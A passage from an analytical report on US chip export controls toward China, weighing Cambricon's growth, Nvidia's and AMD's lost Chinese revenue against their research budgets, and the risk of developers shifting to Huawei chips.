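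Cambricon, a Beijing designer of AI chips, is still small beside Nvidia, though critics could cite its growth as proof that the controls were creating a rival. Its revenue rose by more than 4,300% in the first half of 2025, but only to about $400 million, a twentieth of what Nvidia expected to lose in the July quarter alone. China's ban on Nvidia purchases also shields Chinese chipmakers from competition, so Huawei and Cambricon would keep much of that protection if Washington lifted its controls.

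### Whether lost sales weaken US research

Nvidia is not short of money for research. For the quarter to October 2026, it forecast revenue of about $108 billion, a gross margin of 74% and operating expenses of about $9.2 billion (S&P Global, 2026). Gross profit would therefore be about $80 billion, far more than the operating expenses, which include all research and development. The forecast assumed no revenue from data-centre computing chips in China. In August 2025 Huang put the Chinese opportunity at $50 billion a year (Fortune, 2025). Even if Nvidia captured all of it, the extra $12.5 billion or so a quarter would make little difference to whether the company could afford to develop its next chip.

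The loss is also smaller than the size of the Chinese market suggests, because Nvidia has had trouble making enough chips for everyone else. In November 2025 Nvidia said that its cloud GPUs were sold out. When Washington approved the H200 a few weeks later, TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) estimated that Chinese demand could reach $40–50 billion if supply were unlimited, but noted that additional Chinese orders would compete with those of existing customers. Nvidia might also have passed the US government's 25% surcharge on to Chinese buyers, though it would have to raise its price by a third to keep the same amount per chip. While supply is this tight, Nvidia can often replace a lost Chinese sale with a sale to somebody else, but that would change if demand for AI chips fell.

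The argument about research is stronger for AMD, which had much less profit to absorb its charge in 2025, but even there the effect was temporary. AMD had expected the licence requirement to reduce its revenue that year by about $1.5 billion, around 4% of the $34.6 billion it eventually took in.

Losing developers could do more lasting harm than losing revenue. Huang says about half the world's AI researchers are in China, and Kress argued in November 2025 that America "must win the support of every developer" to lead in AI computing. If Chinese researchers write their software for Huawei's chips first, companies in other countries that use their open models may find those chips more attractive. DeepSeek's released code is an early example of how this could happen. For now, Huawei's limited supply restrains this shift, because foreign customers cannot switch to chips that Huawei needs at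 home.

The November 2026 rule may bring costs that are not counted as lost sales to China. A forecast of no Chinese revenue can still include Nvidia's chip sales to a Malaysian data centre that serves Chinese companies, because the customer is outside China. Nvidia made its $108 billion forecast before BIS restricted this business. Beijing promised "necessary measures" in response, according to CNA's *China slams new US chip curbs, vows 'necessary measures'* (2026). Nanos and colleagues wrote in December that suppliers and investors were already pulling back from anything related to China. Rhodium Group, in *Recursive Self-Denial*, published two days earlier, considers it likely that Washington will settle somewhere between trading chip access for concessions and strict enforcement. American chip companies would then have to plan for a Chinese market that either government could open or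 close at short notice.
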